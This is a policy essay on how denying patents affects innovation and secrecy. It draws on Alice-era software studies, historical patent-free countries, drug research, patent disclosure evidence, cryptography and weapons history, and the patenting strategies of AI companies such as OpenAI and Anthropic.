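| Field | Share of 2013 applications that examiners rejected under *Alice* | Change in yearly applications, 2013 to 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 42.1% | −52.0% |
| Payment systems | 36.7% | +4.2% |
| Commerce | 36.2% | −34.7% |
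| Video games | 27.4% | −18.4% |
| Testing in microbiology | 4.9% | −11.1% |
| Network security | 4.3% | +39.5% |

Patent applications for payment systems did not drop off, even though examiners had rejected more than a third of those from 2013. Companies in that field evidently still thought they had a chance of getting a patent, which a complete bar would have ruled out.

### Measuring which firms lost protection

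To find out how firms reacted, Acikalin and colleagues first had to work out which existing patents the *Alice* ruling had undermined. There were 642,678 candidates, too many to read, so they trained a language model called Longformer on 23,734 applications that examiners had rejected under the ruling, along with granted patents. They tested it on 10,000 other rejected applications mixed with twice as many granted patents. The model classified about 80% correctly, whereas calling every one safe would have scored 67%.

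It judged that 111,420 of the existing patents, about 17%, would probably not survive a challenge. These patents were more likely than others to contain words such as "auction", "mortgage" and "wager".

A firm's exposure is the sum of its patents' values, each multiplied by that patent's risk score, divided by the firm's annual sales. Suppose a company has sales of $400 million and two patents, one worth $10 million with a risk score of 0.9 and the other worth $5 million with a score of 0.2. Its exposure is (9 + 1)/400, or 0.025, which is also one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely firms differ. About two thirds of the firms with patents had almost no exposure.

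The study followed 1,035 publicly traded companies with affected patents and 2,409 of their competitors, comparing 2011–13 with 2015–17. It classified a firm as small if its assets were below the median for companies selling similar products, so even the small firms were big enough to be listed on a stock exchange.

The paper's best-known figure is that *Alice* led to at least 3,237 fewer patents a year in the 20 most affected technologies. Total grants in those technologies still rose, from 31,249 in 2013 to 32,662 in 2017, but the mix changed. Patents in the riskiest tenth of the scoring range made up 8.2% of grants before the ruling but only 3.1% of the 2017 grants that companies had applied for after it. Acikalin and colleagues estimated the shortfall by applying declines like this one to the 2013 numbers.

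Companies may have obtained some of the missing patents by describing their inventions differently. A lawyer who describes an auction method as an improvement in data processing might lower the application's score without changing the invention. The number of high-scoring applications fell along with the number of high-scoring grants, so companies were not simply resubmitting the same text with small changes. They could still have drafted new applications differently from the start.

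### What happened to research spending

In a revised version of the paper, Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024) removed patents that three earlier Supreme Court rulings might have affected. The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation of exposure, which is roughly the difference between the company in the example and one with no patents at risk. The ranges come from valuing patents in two ways, in dollars and by citations.

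| Outcome after *Alice* | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, relative to sales | −49% to −68% | −51% to −75% |
| Research spending, relative to sales | +56% to +93% | No clear change |
| Operating profit, as a share of sales | Down 19 to 31 percentage points | No clear change |
| Market value, relative to book value | −11% to −13% | No clear change |
| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements in annual reports | +46% | No clear change |
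| Spending on buying companies with patents, relative to sales | No clear change | −19% to −23% |

Patenting fell in both versions, but the size of the fall depends heavily on how one counts. In the 2022 version, which used a logarithmic count of patents instead of dividing by sales, the estimated fall was 13.4% for small firms and 9.4% for large ones.

Among the firms most exposed to the ruling, large ones did not cut their research budgets, and small ones spent considerably more on research. If patents had been what made research worthwhile, both groups should have cut back. Acikalin and colleagues think the small firms were trying to escape new competition. Venture capital investment in start-ups with similar products rose sharply after the ruling, and firms have a strong reason to develop new products when anyone may copy their existing ones.

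That explanation makes the result weaker evidence that a patent bar leaves a field untouched. The figures cover all of a company's research, not just the technology that lost protection. A company that could no longer defend its online auction method might have moved its engineers to something patentable, so that its total research spending rose while its work on auctions fell. The study rules out a general collapse in research at these firms, but it can't show whether they kept working on the unprotected technology or shifted to other research.

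The rise at small firms, though large, is also somewhat uncertain. It became statistically weaker when the 2022 version replaced the language model's scores with a simple label for each patent's category. The measure is research spending divided by sales, so it can also rise when sales fall, though neither version found a clear fall in small firms' sales growth. Lower profits partly result from the extra research, because companies count research as an operating cost.

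Investors did not expect the decision to do firms serious harm. In the days around it, share prices fell by 0.1% relative to the market at firms with average exposure and by 0.8% at the most exposed 5% of firms.

Acikalin and Caskurlu report in *Welcome to the ACHP Data Library* that the paper is forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Their released exposure scores come from a newer language model, ModernBERT, so the final estimates may differ from those of 2024.

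### Other evidence on software research

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A rabbit hole to innovation land*, also found that *Alice* did not reduce software research. They argue that it encouraged innovation because companies could no longer accumulate broad, ambiguous patents that obstructed everyone. Part of their evidence is that the value of firms' patents rose, but this is weak support because the average value rises whenever examiners reject the worst patents.

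Start-ups might have suffered more than listed companies, and Kesan and Wang describe a concern that venture capitalists rely on patents when deciding what to fund. In *Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing*, Helmers and Love (2025) tracked the funding rounds of software start-ups with patents and whether their investors eventually managed to sell their stakes. Start-ups heavily exposed to *Alice* did no better or worse than those with little exposure. The comparison can't include companies that were never founded because patents were unavailable, but if investors saw patent protection as essential, the exposed start-ups should have struggled to raise money.

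By contrast, a working paper on individual patents by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found that firms did 37% less follow-on research after their patent protection weakened. ITIF (2021), an American think tank that supports strong patent rights, highlights the paper.

The two results are compatible. A firm that loses one patent still faces rivals with patents of their own, and may do better to move to a subject where it can get protection. When a whole field loses patent protection, those rivals lose their patents too, which makes secrecy safer. Arora's estimate is therefore probably too high for a rule that covers a whole field, but it does suggest that a firm's research can depend on its patents.

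### Signs that software firms turned to secrecy

Small firms' annual reports discussed non-disclosure agreements much more after *Alice*, as the table shows. Acikalin and colleagues conclude that these firms had employees sign more of these agreements. But they counted paragraphs in reports to investors, not contracts. A company that had always used such agreements might have started mentioning them to reassure shareholders about the loss of patents. Mentions of non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, did not clearly increase.

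*From Patents to Secrets* (Risch, 2022) looked for the same shift in court records. A company can sue for patent infringement and trade secret theft in the same case. If companies were keeping more of their software secret, they should have combined these claims more often after the Supreme Court began restricting patents in 2010.

Risch used a triple comparison, which adds another control group to difference-in-differences. It compares lawsuits before and after the rulings, software patents with other patents, and companies that sell products or services with other plaintiffs, such as firms that only own patents. These invented figures show the share of patent suits that include a trade secret claim:

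| Plaintiff | Type of patent | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells products | Software | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Sells products | Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Only owns patents | Software | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Only owns patents | Other | 2% | 2% | 0 |

Among firms that sell products, the software share rose by 5 points more than the share for other patents. Among firms that only own patents, this difference was zero. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an estimate of 5 points and removes the effect of anything that affected all software lawsuits, such as a change in how courts handled them.

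Risch found that product and service companies with software patents became 50% more likely to include a trade secret claim in their lawsuits, while other plaintiffs showed no increase. We would expect this pattern if companies that lost patent protection turned to secrecy when they had something they could keep secret.

However, the share could also have risen without any company becoming more secretive. Suppose product companies normally file 100 software patent suits a year, 10 of them with trade secret claims. After the rulings, they decide 33 of the patent-only suits are no longer worth filing. Trade secret claims now appear in 10 of 67 suits, so the share has risen from 10% to 15%, the same 50% increase. Comparing product companies with firms that only own patents would not reveal this problem, because those firms rarely have trade secrets.

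Lawsuits also miss most secrecy, because a secret that never leaks produces no case and a company that gives up patents altogether drops out of a sample of patent suits. The true shift could therefore be much larger or smaller than 50%. Risch's result and the annual reports together make some concealment likely, but they do not show how much software disappeared from public view.

### Fewer obstacles for large companies

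*Alice* also reduced the number of patent lawsuits against large firms with exposed patents, both from companies that make products and from "patent trolls", which make money by suing. The estimate in the 2022 version implies that a large firm with exposure one standard deviation higher faced about 0.11 fewer suits a year; the average across all firms before the ruling was 0.28. Small firms saw no such drop. As Acikalin and colleagues note, lawsuit counts probably understate the change because many disputes never reach court.

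Large firms also spent less on buying companies with patents. According to the study, this was because they could now copy an invention without paying for it. A smaller company that might once have sold itself to a large rival had less to offer.

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, found that when courts invalidated large companies' patents, smaller firms produced more follow-on inventions. This is a benefit in ordinary software, but in a dangerous field the same effect would mean that a bar on patents helped some companies move faster. Congress hoped for such an effect in 1946, when it freed nuclear researchers from patent disputes.

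### Nineteenth-century countries without patents

The main study of *Alice* covers only software, and firms in it had just three years to adjust. The economic historian Petra Moser looked at what happened over decades in countries that had no patent laws. In *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005), she used close to 15,000 exhibits from the catalogues of two world's fairs, held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The exhibits came from 12 countries in 1851 and 10 in 1876.

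World's fairs are a good source because exhibitors could show an invention with or without a patent. Patent records would have shown nothing for a country such as Switzerland, which had no patent law at the time of either fair.

Inventors in countries without patents kept inventing, but they concentrated on fewer industries. Scientific instruments made up about a quarter of their exhibits, compared with no more than a seventh of those from other countries. Instrument makers could often keep their methods secret. Machinery was easier to copy, and countries without patent laws exhibited relatively little of it.

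The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869, which allows a useful before-and-after comparison. Food processing, another industry where secrecy worked well, grew from 11% of Dutch exhibits at the 1851 fair to 37% at the 1876 fair. Dutch politicians had abolished patents for reasons unrelated to food, which makes it less likely that a booming food industry caused the change in the law. But much else changed in the Dutch economy during the 25 years between the fairs.

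Moser's evidence suggests that a lack of patents shifts inventors towards inventions that are easy to hide. It can't show whether they produced less overall, because food's share of inventions could rise through more food inventions or fewer machines. The catalogues also couldn't include a process whose owner refused to exhibit anything made with it. If a modern government barred patents in only one dangerous field, inventors would have more alternatives than the Swiss did, since they could still get patents in every other field.

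### Cancer drugs

A patent bar seems most likely to suppress research in medicine, because secrecy barely protects a new drug and a company may spend years on trials before its first sale. *Alice* offers little evidence on this, although it affected some medical work. Acikalin and colleagues cite Kesan and Wang's finding that the share of final decisions in bioinformatics that rejected claims as ineligible rose from about 18% to 72%. But their own study of research spending grouped bioinformatics companies with software firms.

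In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied weaker patent protection for drugs without relying on a change in patent law. A company usually applies for a patent before it begins trials, so a long trial uses up much of the 20-year term. A drug approved 8 years after the application has 12 years of protected sales, while one approved after 16 years has only 4.

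Trials take longer for patients with early-stage cancer because researchers often have to wait to see who survives, and these patients live longer. Budish and colleagues compared the amount of research on different cancers and stages, and found that private companies did much less research on those that needed long trials. The companies favored drugs for advanced disease over early treatment and prevention.

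Evidence from blood cancers helps rule out the explanation that early cancers are simply harder to treat scientifically. Regulators often accept an early sign of success for these diseases, such as a change in blood cell counts, so even trials for patients with good survival prospects can be short. Companies did not neglect those patients in the same way.

The study does not fully isolate the effect of patents, because impatient investors would also avoid projects that take 16 years to pay off. It also covers the loss of only some years of protection. If shorter patents discourage drug research, having none should discourage it more, unless a government provides another reward.

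### Which technologies a bar would suppress

Denying patents is most likely to suppress a technology when a company must spend heavily before it can sell anything and selling the product reveals how the invention works. Drugs meet both conditions, while much software meets neither because a company can start selling it quickly and run it on its own computers, where customers see only the results. High cost alone does not predict suppression, since a uranium enrichment process can cost billions and still earn its owner money as a secret.

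Concealment is the more likely outcome when the owner can sell the product and keep the method secret. Dutch food producers could do this, and many of the firms in Risch's study probably could too.

Whether people move to another field depends more on their skills than on the invention. A programmer working on auctions can move to network security within weeks, while a specialist in one class of drugs has fewer choices. A patent bar is therefore more likely to push people out of a dangerous field when a similar, patentable field can use the same skills. Such moves can last long after the original reason has gone, as they did for the firms that left their field after a wartime secrecy order.

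Denying patents gives companies much less reason to leave the country than banning their research would. Patents depend on where a company wants protection, not on where its laboratory is. A German company applying for an American patent was still subject to *Alice*, the Supreme Court decision that restricted software patents, and an American company could still apply for a German patent without moving anyone there. Researchers do have a reason to move if a government prohibits their work or forbids them to share it, whether or not the work can be patented.

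## What the public loses, or is spared, when an invention is not published

If inventors respond to a patent bar by hiding their work, the public loses whatever it would have learned from their patents. That may be very little, since several legal scholars think engineers hardly use patents. The loss may even be welcome if the most attentive readers would have been trying to build a weapon.

### Why some scholars think patents teach little

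Roin (2005), in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)*, argued that patents play "an insignificant role" in spreading research results between firms. One reason is that applicants want the broadest possible rights and do not want to teach competitors, so their lawyers often write vaguely. Devlin (2010), in *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*, considers information technology patents perhaps the worst in this respect and thinks a minority of patents convey no meaningful information.

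Engineers may also have a legal reason not to read patents. American courts can triple the damages against a company that infringed a patent deliberately, and deliberate infringement is harder to prove if nobody at the company had seen the patent. Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, explains that a company that learned of a relevant patent used to have to pay a lawyer $20,000 to $100,000 for an opinion that it was not infringing or that the patent was invalid. Many companies told their researchers to look for technical information elsewhere.

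Devlin adds that people often patent inventions that the product reveals anyway, like the hinge in the earlier example. But he concedes that taking a product apart can be slow and expensive, and that an engineer who works out the invention may keep it private. Many patented inventions also never reach the market, so there is no product to examine.

Fromer (2009), in *Patent Disclosure*, thinks disclosure should be central to the patent system but agrees that patents convey technical information poorly. She blames confusing documents, poor indexing, the legal risk of reading patents and weak enforcement of the duty to explain the invention. Chemistry is an exception that supports her point about indexing, because its main databases include patents alongside journal articles, and chemists rely on patents much more than other researchers do.

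### What researchers say they learn

Ouellette reviewed the surveys cited by sceptics of patent disclosure and found that they suggest patents are a useful source of information. In a 1994 survey, 49.1% of research managers at American manufacturers called patents a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project. More managers, 61.8%, said the same of publications, but fewer said so of conferences or competitors' products. In Japan, patents ranked first, at 85.4%.

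In October 2010 she sent her own survey to 1,078 nanotechnology researchers. Three quarters of the 211 whose answers she used worked in universities, where people depend more on papers than on patents. Even so, 64% had read someone else's patent for their research. Most of these readers had looked for technical information, and 60% of those who looked had found something useful.

Some of Ouellette's respondents mentioned practical recipes that never appear in journals. One industrial researcher trusted patents more than papers because academics sometimes leave out essential steps to stop rivals from catching up. But only 38% of the patent readers thought that they or a colleague could recreate the invention without more information. Researchers who had never read a patent mostly assumed that doing so would not help them. Fear of a lawsuit was not deterring respondents from reading patents.

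Just 30% of respondents to the survey had ever found useful technical information in a patent, and only a fifth of the people contacted replied. The survey refutes the claim that nobody learns from patents, but it can't show how much invention results from what readers learn.

### What happened when patents became easier to read

Before the internet, an inventor had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries to search the full collection of American patents. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, when the office began a campaign to open at least one in every state. It reached that goal in 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) uses the library openings to measure the effect of access to patents. Each opening let local inventors read more patents without changing anyone's patent rights.

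The study compared areas around the new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries in the same state that held other government documents. After a patent library opened, the number of patents from inventors within 15 miles rose by 8% to 20% relative to the comparison areas. The preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles.

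Patent libraries also had trained staff who helped people search earlier inventions, so some of the increase could have come from inventors who found it easier to apply. But most of the extra patents used technical words that were new to the area but not to the country, and the effect was strongest in chemistry, where patents are most informative. Both results suggest that inventors were learning from the patents they read. However, libraries applied to join the programme, so a similar pattern could have appeared if a librarian applied after correctly foreseeing a local boom.

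A change in US law provides nationwide evidence. Before 2000, the patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 introduced publication at 18 months, although applicants who gave up foreign patents could opt out. According to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, 26 Nobel laureates opposed the change because they thought it would stifle invention.

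In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu paired 316,563 American patent applications from 1998 to 2003 with European applications for the same inventions. The European patents served as the comparison group because the European office had always published at 18 months. After the United States also began publishing at 18 months, citations to the American patents rose by 14.7% over ten years relative to their European counterparts, and the first citation arrived about 25% sooner. Overlap between very similar inventions also fell, which suggests that inventors were avoiding duplicate work.

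Companies whose patents appeared about 16 months earlier, relative to other companies' patents, also raised their research spending by 4%. The laureates' fear therefore seems to have been mistaken, at least for large listed firms. Part of the rise in citations may have come from American examiners, who tend to cite American documents and now had them sooner. But the European counterparts were already public, so the study probably understates the effect of publishing an otherwise secret invention.

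These studies measure only the value of reading the patent. A patent also lets its owner talk more freely about the invention in scientific papers and at trade shows, because listeners can't legally copy it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this "peripheral" disclosure. The fall of about 40% they found in later invention came from losing both the published patent and this peripheral disclosure.

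The evidence is enough to conclude that the public loses something when a patent is not published. The loss is probably largest in chemistry, since Ouellette (2017), in *Who reads patents?*, also found that researchers in chemistry and biotechnology use patents most. These fields also produce chemical and biological weapons.

### Who benefits when a dangerous invention becomes public

In the harm formula for the 100 projects, publication increases harm by helping imitators and reduces it by helping defenders. Regulators and the public can also learn from publication that an invention exists and who owns it, but the formula leaves this out.

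Knowing who owns an invention is useful even to a reader who learns no new technique. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical licensing deals came about 10 months sooner once applications began to be published 18 months after filing, because companies learned sooner what was available. A safety regulator could learn of inventions in the same way, and might need only a title, an owner and a general description.

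Announcing an invention without its method therefore has very different effects from publishing a patent:

| What becomes public | Imitators | Defenders | Regulators and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | Can copy it or build on it | Can design and test a remedy | Know it exists and can have experts check it |
| Only the fact that it exists | Know that a search can succeed | Can prepare if they know what to protect | Know it exists but must trust the owner's description |
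| Nothing | Have to think of it themselves | Have no warning | Do not know it exists |

Patent law requires the full method, so an inventor can't obtain a patent by giving only a warning.

### Iraq and the declassified literature

Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium in the 1980s shows how much a weapons programme can gain from published work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iraq had been building calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium atoms. The United States had used calutrons to make fuel for the Hiroshima bomb. It then switched to cheaper methods and declassified much of the technical literature, including some patents.

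Iraqi scientists studied this literature, though it is unclear how much the patents added to the reports and journal articles. Publication saved the Iraqis from finding out for themselves whether the process worked. It also gave them a method that foreign governments were not watching for, because few people expected anyone to revive it.

But the published material did not give the Iraqis a bomb. They still had to learn how to build the calutrons and keep them running. After nearly a decade of expensive work, the machines had produced little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium, on average far below weapons grade.

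Iraq's gas centrifuge project allows a comparison between published and secret information. The team began in 1987 with an early American design from the open literature and made little progress. It advanced much faster after German engineers with experience in the European centrifuge industry supplied secret designs and advice. The comparison isn't exact, because the later design was also better, but it suggests that a government worried about centrifuges should have paid more attention to a few experienced engineers than to old publications.

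### Patents that governments tried to take back

In 1975 British newspapers reported that public libraries held patent specifications on VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. The government had declassified the specifications a few years earlier. Officials withdrew them, but could not know who had already read or copied them.

A bar on patents for chemical weapons would have prevented this mistake. As with the Manhattan Project, officials had patented a weapon to secure ownership of it, not to recover its cost, and ordinary patents eventually become public. Publication did little to help defend against the weapon, because the government laboratories that developed antidotes and detectors already had the information.

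Patents are only a small part of the dangerous technical information that gets published. The *New York Times* reported in February 2002 that American officials had begun withdrawing more than 6,600 technical documents, mostly on the production of chemical and biological weapons. These were government reports, so denying patents would not have kept them out of circulation.

### How open research strengthened cryptography

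Cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, is the best example of a sensitive field where publication helped defenders. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had few rivals. It became alarmed when universities and private inventors began to catch up.

In April 1978 the patent office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It sent another that month to Carl Nicolai and his partners, private inventors in Seattle who had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler. The NSA had asked for both orders. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months, but it kept Nicolai's in place until October.

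Davida received the order only because he had sought a patent. Other researchers had already published far more important work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical system of this kind that later protected much of the internet's commerce. Both universities obtained patents, but they applied after the researchers had made the ideas public, so a bar on patents would probably not have kept either invention secret.

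Mathematicians working for the British government discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, but the government kept the work secret until 1997. Secrecy did not stop American researchers from finding the same ideas within a few years, and in the meantime banks and businesses could not use them for protection.

In 1974 IBM's designers knew of a powerful technique for attacking codes, later called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard against it. At the NSA's request, they did not publish the technique. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. For about 16 years the secrecy may have kept it from potential attackers, but it also kept it from other designers, and several of their codes turned out to be vulnerable.

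The American government came to rely on open criticism. In 1997 its standards agency, NIST, invited proposals for a new encryption standard and let anyone try to break them. It chose the winner, now known as AES, in 2000. It later ran a similar contest for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In 2022 outside researchers broke two candidates with ordinary computers, and NIST adopted neither. If the researchers had kept those attacks secret, governments and companies might have come to depend on encryption that an enemy could break.

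AI systems now do some of the work of finding cryptographic weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, and a faster attack on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. Claude needed about 60 hours for the work on HAWK, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

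The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing of the results because the world is replacing its older cryptographic systems, and public attacks can expose bad replacements before people rely on them. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green also explains how publication lets outsiders check a discovery. They can run the code for a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, to see whether it works, but subtler results, such as the one on AES, are harder to verify.

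Cryptography is unusually favourable to publication because defenders can replace a broken code. After that, the published attack is useful mainly against old data and people who did not switch. Defenders against the nerve agent VX have no equivalent option, because they cannot replace the human nervous system with a resistant one. How much publication helps defenders therefore depends on whether a remedy exists and how quickly people can adopt it.

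### The December 2026 disclosure

The July attacks could safely appear in full because nobody depended on the systems they broke. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

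The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies intend to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The warning gave defenders a reason to switch quickly while withholding the technique from attackers. Defenders don't need to know how an attack works if they already have a safe replacement. But rivals could infer from the warning that there were weaknesses to find, much as a Soviet physicist in the early 1940s inferred from missing American journal articles that nuclear research had become secret.

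The public can't easily judge how serious the danger is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two government notices from 2 December. One, from three federal bodies including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the NSA alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger will take time to develop, but readers without the technical details have to trust the companies and officials who have seen them.

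The separate discoveries suggest that the methods may not stay secret for long. Suppose five other organisations each have an independent 20% chance of finding a weakness in any year. The chance that none of them has found it is about 33% after one year (0.8⁵) and less than 4% after three. With only one other organisation, the chances would be 80% and 51%. Discovery would also become more likely as AI models improved.

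The statement leaves out whether the two companies found the same weaknesses and how far apart the discoveries were, which would help with an estimate. The companies also build similar models and run similar tests, so one company's success may be weaker evidence of what a distant laboratory could do. Still, the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs."

Secrecy can be useful here even if it lasts only a year or two, because it has to hold only until people have changed their systems. The companies therefore have a reason to combine secrecy with a public warning, because without one most organisations would have had no new reason to switch before someone else found the weaknesses. The same delay would be much less useful for a danger with no remedy, since the world would be no better prepared when the secret came out.

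## How AI companies protect their research now

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods in December 2026 because publishing them would have been dangerous. AI companies keep much more of their research secret because competitors would use it, and the newer companies rarely patent it.

### What companies say in surveys

In a survey that Richard Levin and colleagues at Yale ran in the early 1980s, research managers at American manufacturers rated secrecy above patents for protecting new processes but below them for new products. When Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked similar questions in 1994, managers rated secrecy above patents for both.

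Those surveys covered manufacturing, but official figures now cover software too. In 2018, 40.6% of American software publishers rated trade secrets very important and another 28.0% somewhat important, according to *Importance of trade secrets, by industry*, a table from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering. Across all industries, only 8.6% of companies rated trade secrets very important, and 3.3% said the same of patents on inventions (NCSES's *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*). Both figures are low because most companies invent nothing, but NCSES reports that companies doing research also rate trade secrets above patents.

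In a later survey, 7.3% of companies reported having trade secrets in 2021 and 1.6% reported having patents on inventions. Among manufacturers, the shares were 20.7% and 8.3% (NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*).

These figures make secrecy look normal for software, but they predate ChatGPT, and few of the 7,828 software publishers in the 2018 table could have been training large AI models. Evidence about the leading AI developers has to come from their patents and publications.

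### From publishing with patents to publishing less

Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, explained why large technology companies were collecting AI patents while giving away much of their research. A company with many patents could countersue anyone who sued it, and a Google patent lawyer compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Publishing attracted researchers and customers. Apple, known for its secrecy, had trouble hiring machine learning experts until it began letting them publish in 2017. Google gave away its TensorFlow software partly because it hoped users would rent its cloud computers to run it.

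Calvin and Leung also noticed that investment in AI had grown enormously while nobody was sure which AI inventions could be patented. They took this as a sign that the field did not need patents to innovate.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete with Google for the lead, have never built up patents on that scale. The patent data company behind IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) counted AI patent applications for 2025, and IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) gives some of the worldwide totals:

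| Company | US applications | Worldwide applications |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |

The count came out in July 2026, when most new applications filed after January 2025 would still have been confidential. It may cover applications published in 2025, or it may be too low. Neither would explain why Google had almost 50 times as many applications as OpenAI.

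Chinese AI companies differ in how much they patent. DeepSeek, which releases its models for anyone to download, had no patents in the count, but Tencent and Baidu are among the world's largest owners of generative AI patents, according to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a report from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. American figures understate Chinese patenting because Chinese applicants file mostly at home. IFI CLAIMS found only four US applications from Alibaba in 2025, but Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, owns 353 generative AI patent families (groups of filings that cover the same invention).

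Patent counts are a poor guide to who builds the best models. SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecoms company, owns the most generative AI patents, with 2,985 patent families. It filed nearly all of them in 2023. The number of generative AI families published worldwide doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 37,808, so the field as a whole has not given up on patents.

### What the patents cover

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a study by the patent advisory firm PatentVest, examined all 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired the other 20 by buying the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. Because OpenAI often files several families on one invention, the 69 cover about 35 inventions.

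Most of OpenAI's own patents protect features that customers can see. One covers how ChatGPT edits text inside a document, and OpenAI applied for it three days before launching that feature, Canvas. Four others cover video generation and have a filing date one day before OpenAI announced its video model, Sora. Another covers the 50% discount customers get when they send the same text to a model again. The World Intellectual Property Organization also concluded that OpenAI patents products, not the basic design of its models.

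PatentVest found no patent on the design of OpenAI's language models, on the main stage of their training or on the methods that make them behave as intended. But OpenAI has patented some training methods for narrower purposes, including one that teaches a model to operate a computer. Engineers train a small model on videos in which people have labelled every click and keystroke. That model then labels a huge collection of ordinary internet videos, and engineers train a second model on the result. OpenAI has also patented the training of Whisper, its speech recognition system, and a way to train a fast search model on the answers of a slower one.

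Patents are more useful for chips because a rival can buy a chip and take it apart. OpenAI has filed one chip patent, on a way to connect a processor to memory that would normally be too far away. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has 497 generative AI patent families by WIPO's count, though many of these cover software.

Anthropic owns about 17 patent families, but PatentVest traced only one to the company's own research. That one covers software that lets an AI model operate a computer, which is also a product. Anthropic acquired nearly all the others, and patent records name IBM on the oldest. PatentVest's finding of only one in-house family seems to conflict with IFI CLAIMS's count of seven US applications for 2025 alone. Some of those seven could be new applications in families that Anthropic acquired, or PatentVest may have missed some.

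PatentVest describes OpenAI's approach as patenting what competitors can observe and keeping the rest secret, which is what Ganglmair and Reimers's model predicts. Google fits the model less well. It owns 1,083 generative AI patent families and has tried to patent at least one general training method.

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, provided the other party does not threaten it with a claim or harm the company or its users. The law professor Crouch, in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?* (2024), thought the wording so ambiguous that the pledge might be mainly public relations. Still, PatentVest found no patent lawsuit that OpenAI had started by July 2026.

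### Why secrecy suits training methods

A company trains its models on its own or rented computers, and customers see only the answers. If OpenAI patented a better way to order its training data, it would have to publish the method and would probably never find out whether Google was using it. Keeping the method secret avoids both problems.

Secrecy is also faster than patenting. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that getting a patent can take longer than the commercial life of the technology. Some of the most valuable knowledge, such as which approaches failed, also can't be patented because there is no invention to claim. A rival could use that knowledge to avoid repeating an expensive failed experiment.

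As AI does more of the research, secrecy gains another advantage. A US patent needs a human inventor, but Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025) note in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, a law firm's analysis, that trade secret law protects information no matter who or what produced it. They list training data, model outputs and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) among the things a company might protect as secrets. But the company has to define each secret precisely, and courts will not accept a claim as broad as "machine learning".

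Uncertainty about what is patentable also gives companies a reason to prefer secrecy, though probably a weaker one. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, invalidated four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and decide which programmes to broadcast where. Recentive conceded that it had not invented a new kind of machine learning and that any suitable technique would do. The court held that applying existing machine learning to a new kind of data is an abstract idea, and so cannot be patented, unless the patent also improves the machine learning.

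The patent office's appeal board soon applied this reasoning to methods of training models. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, it relied on *Recentive* to reject a Google application. Google's method trained a model on a new task while preserving what it had learned from earlier tasks, which models otherwise tend to lose. According to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025), the board considered repeated training part of the "very nature of machine learning" and therefore not an improvement in technology.
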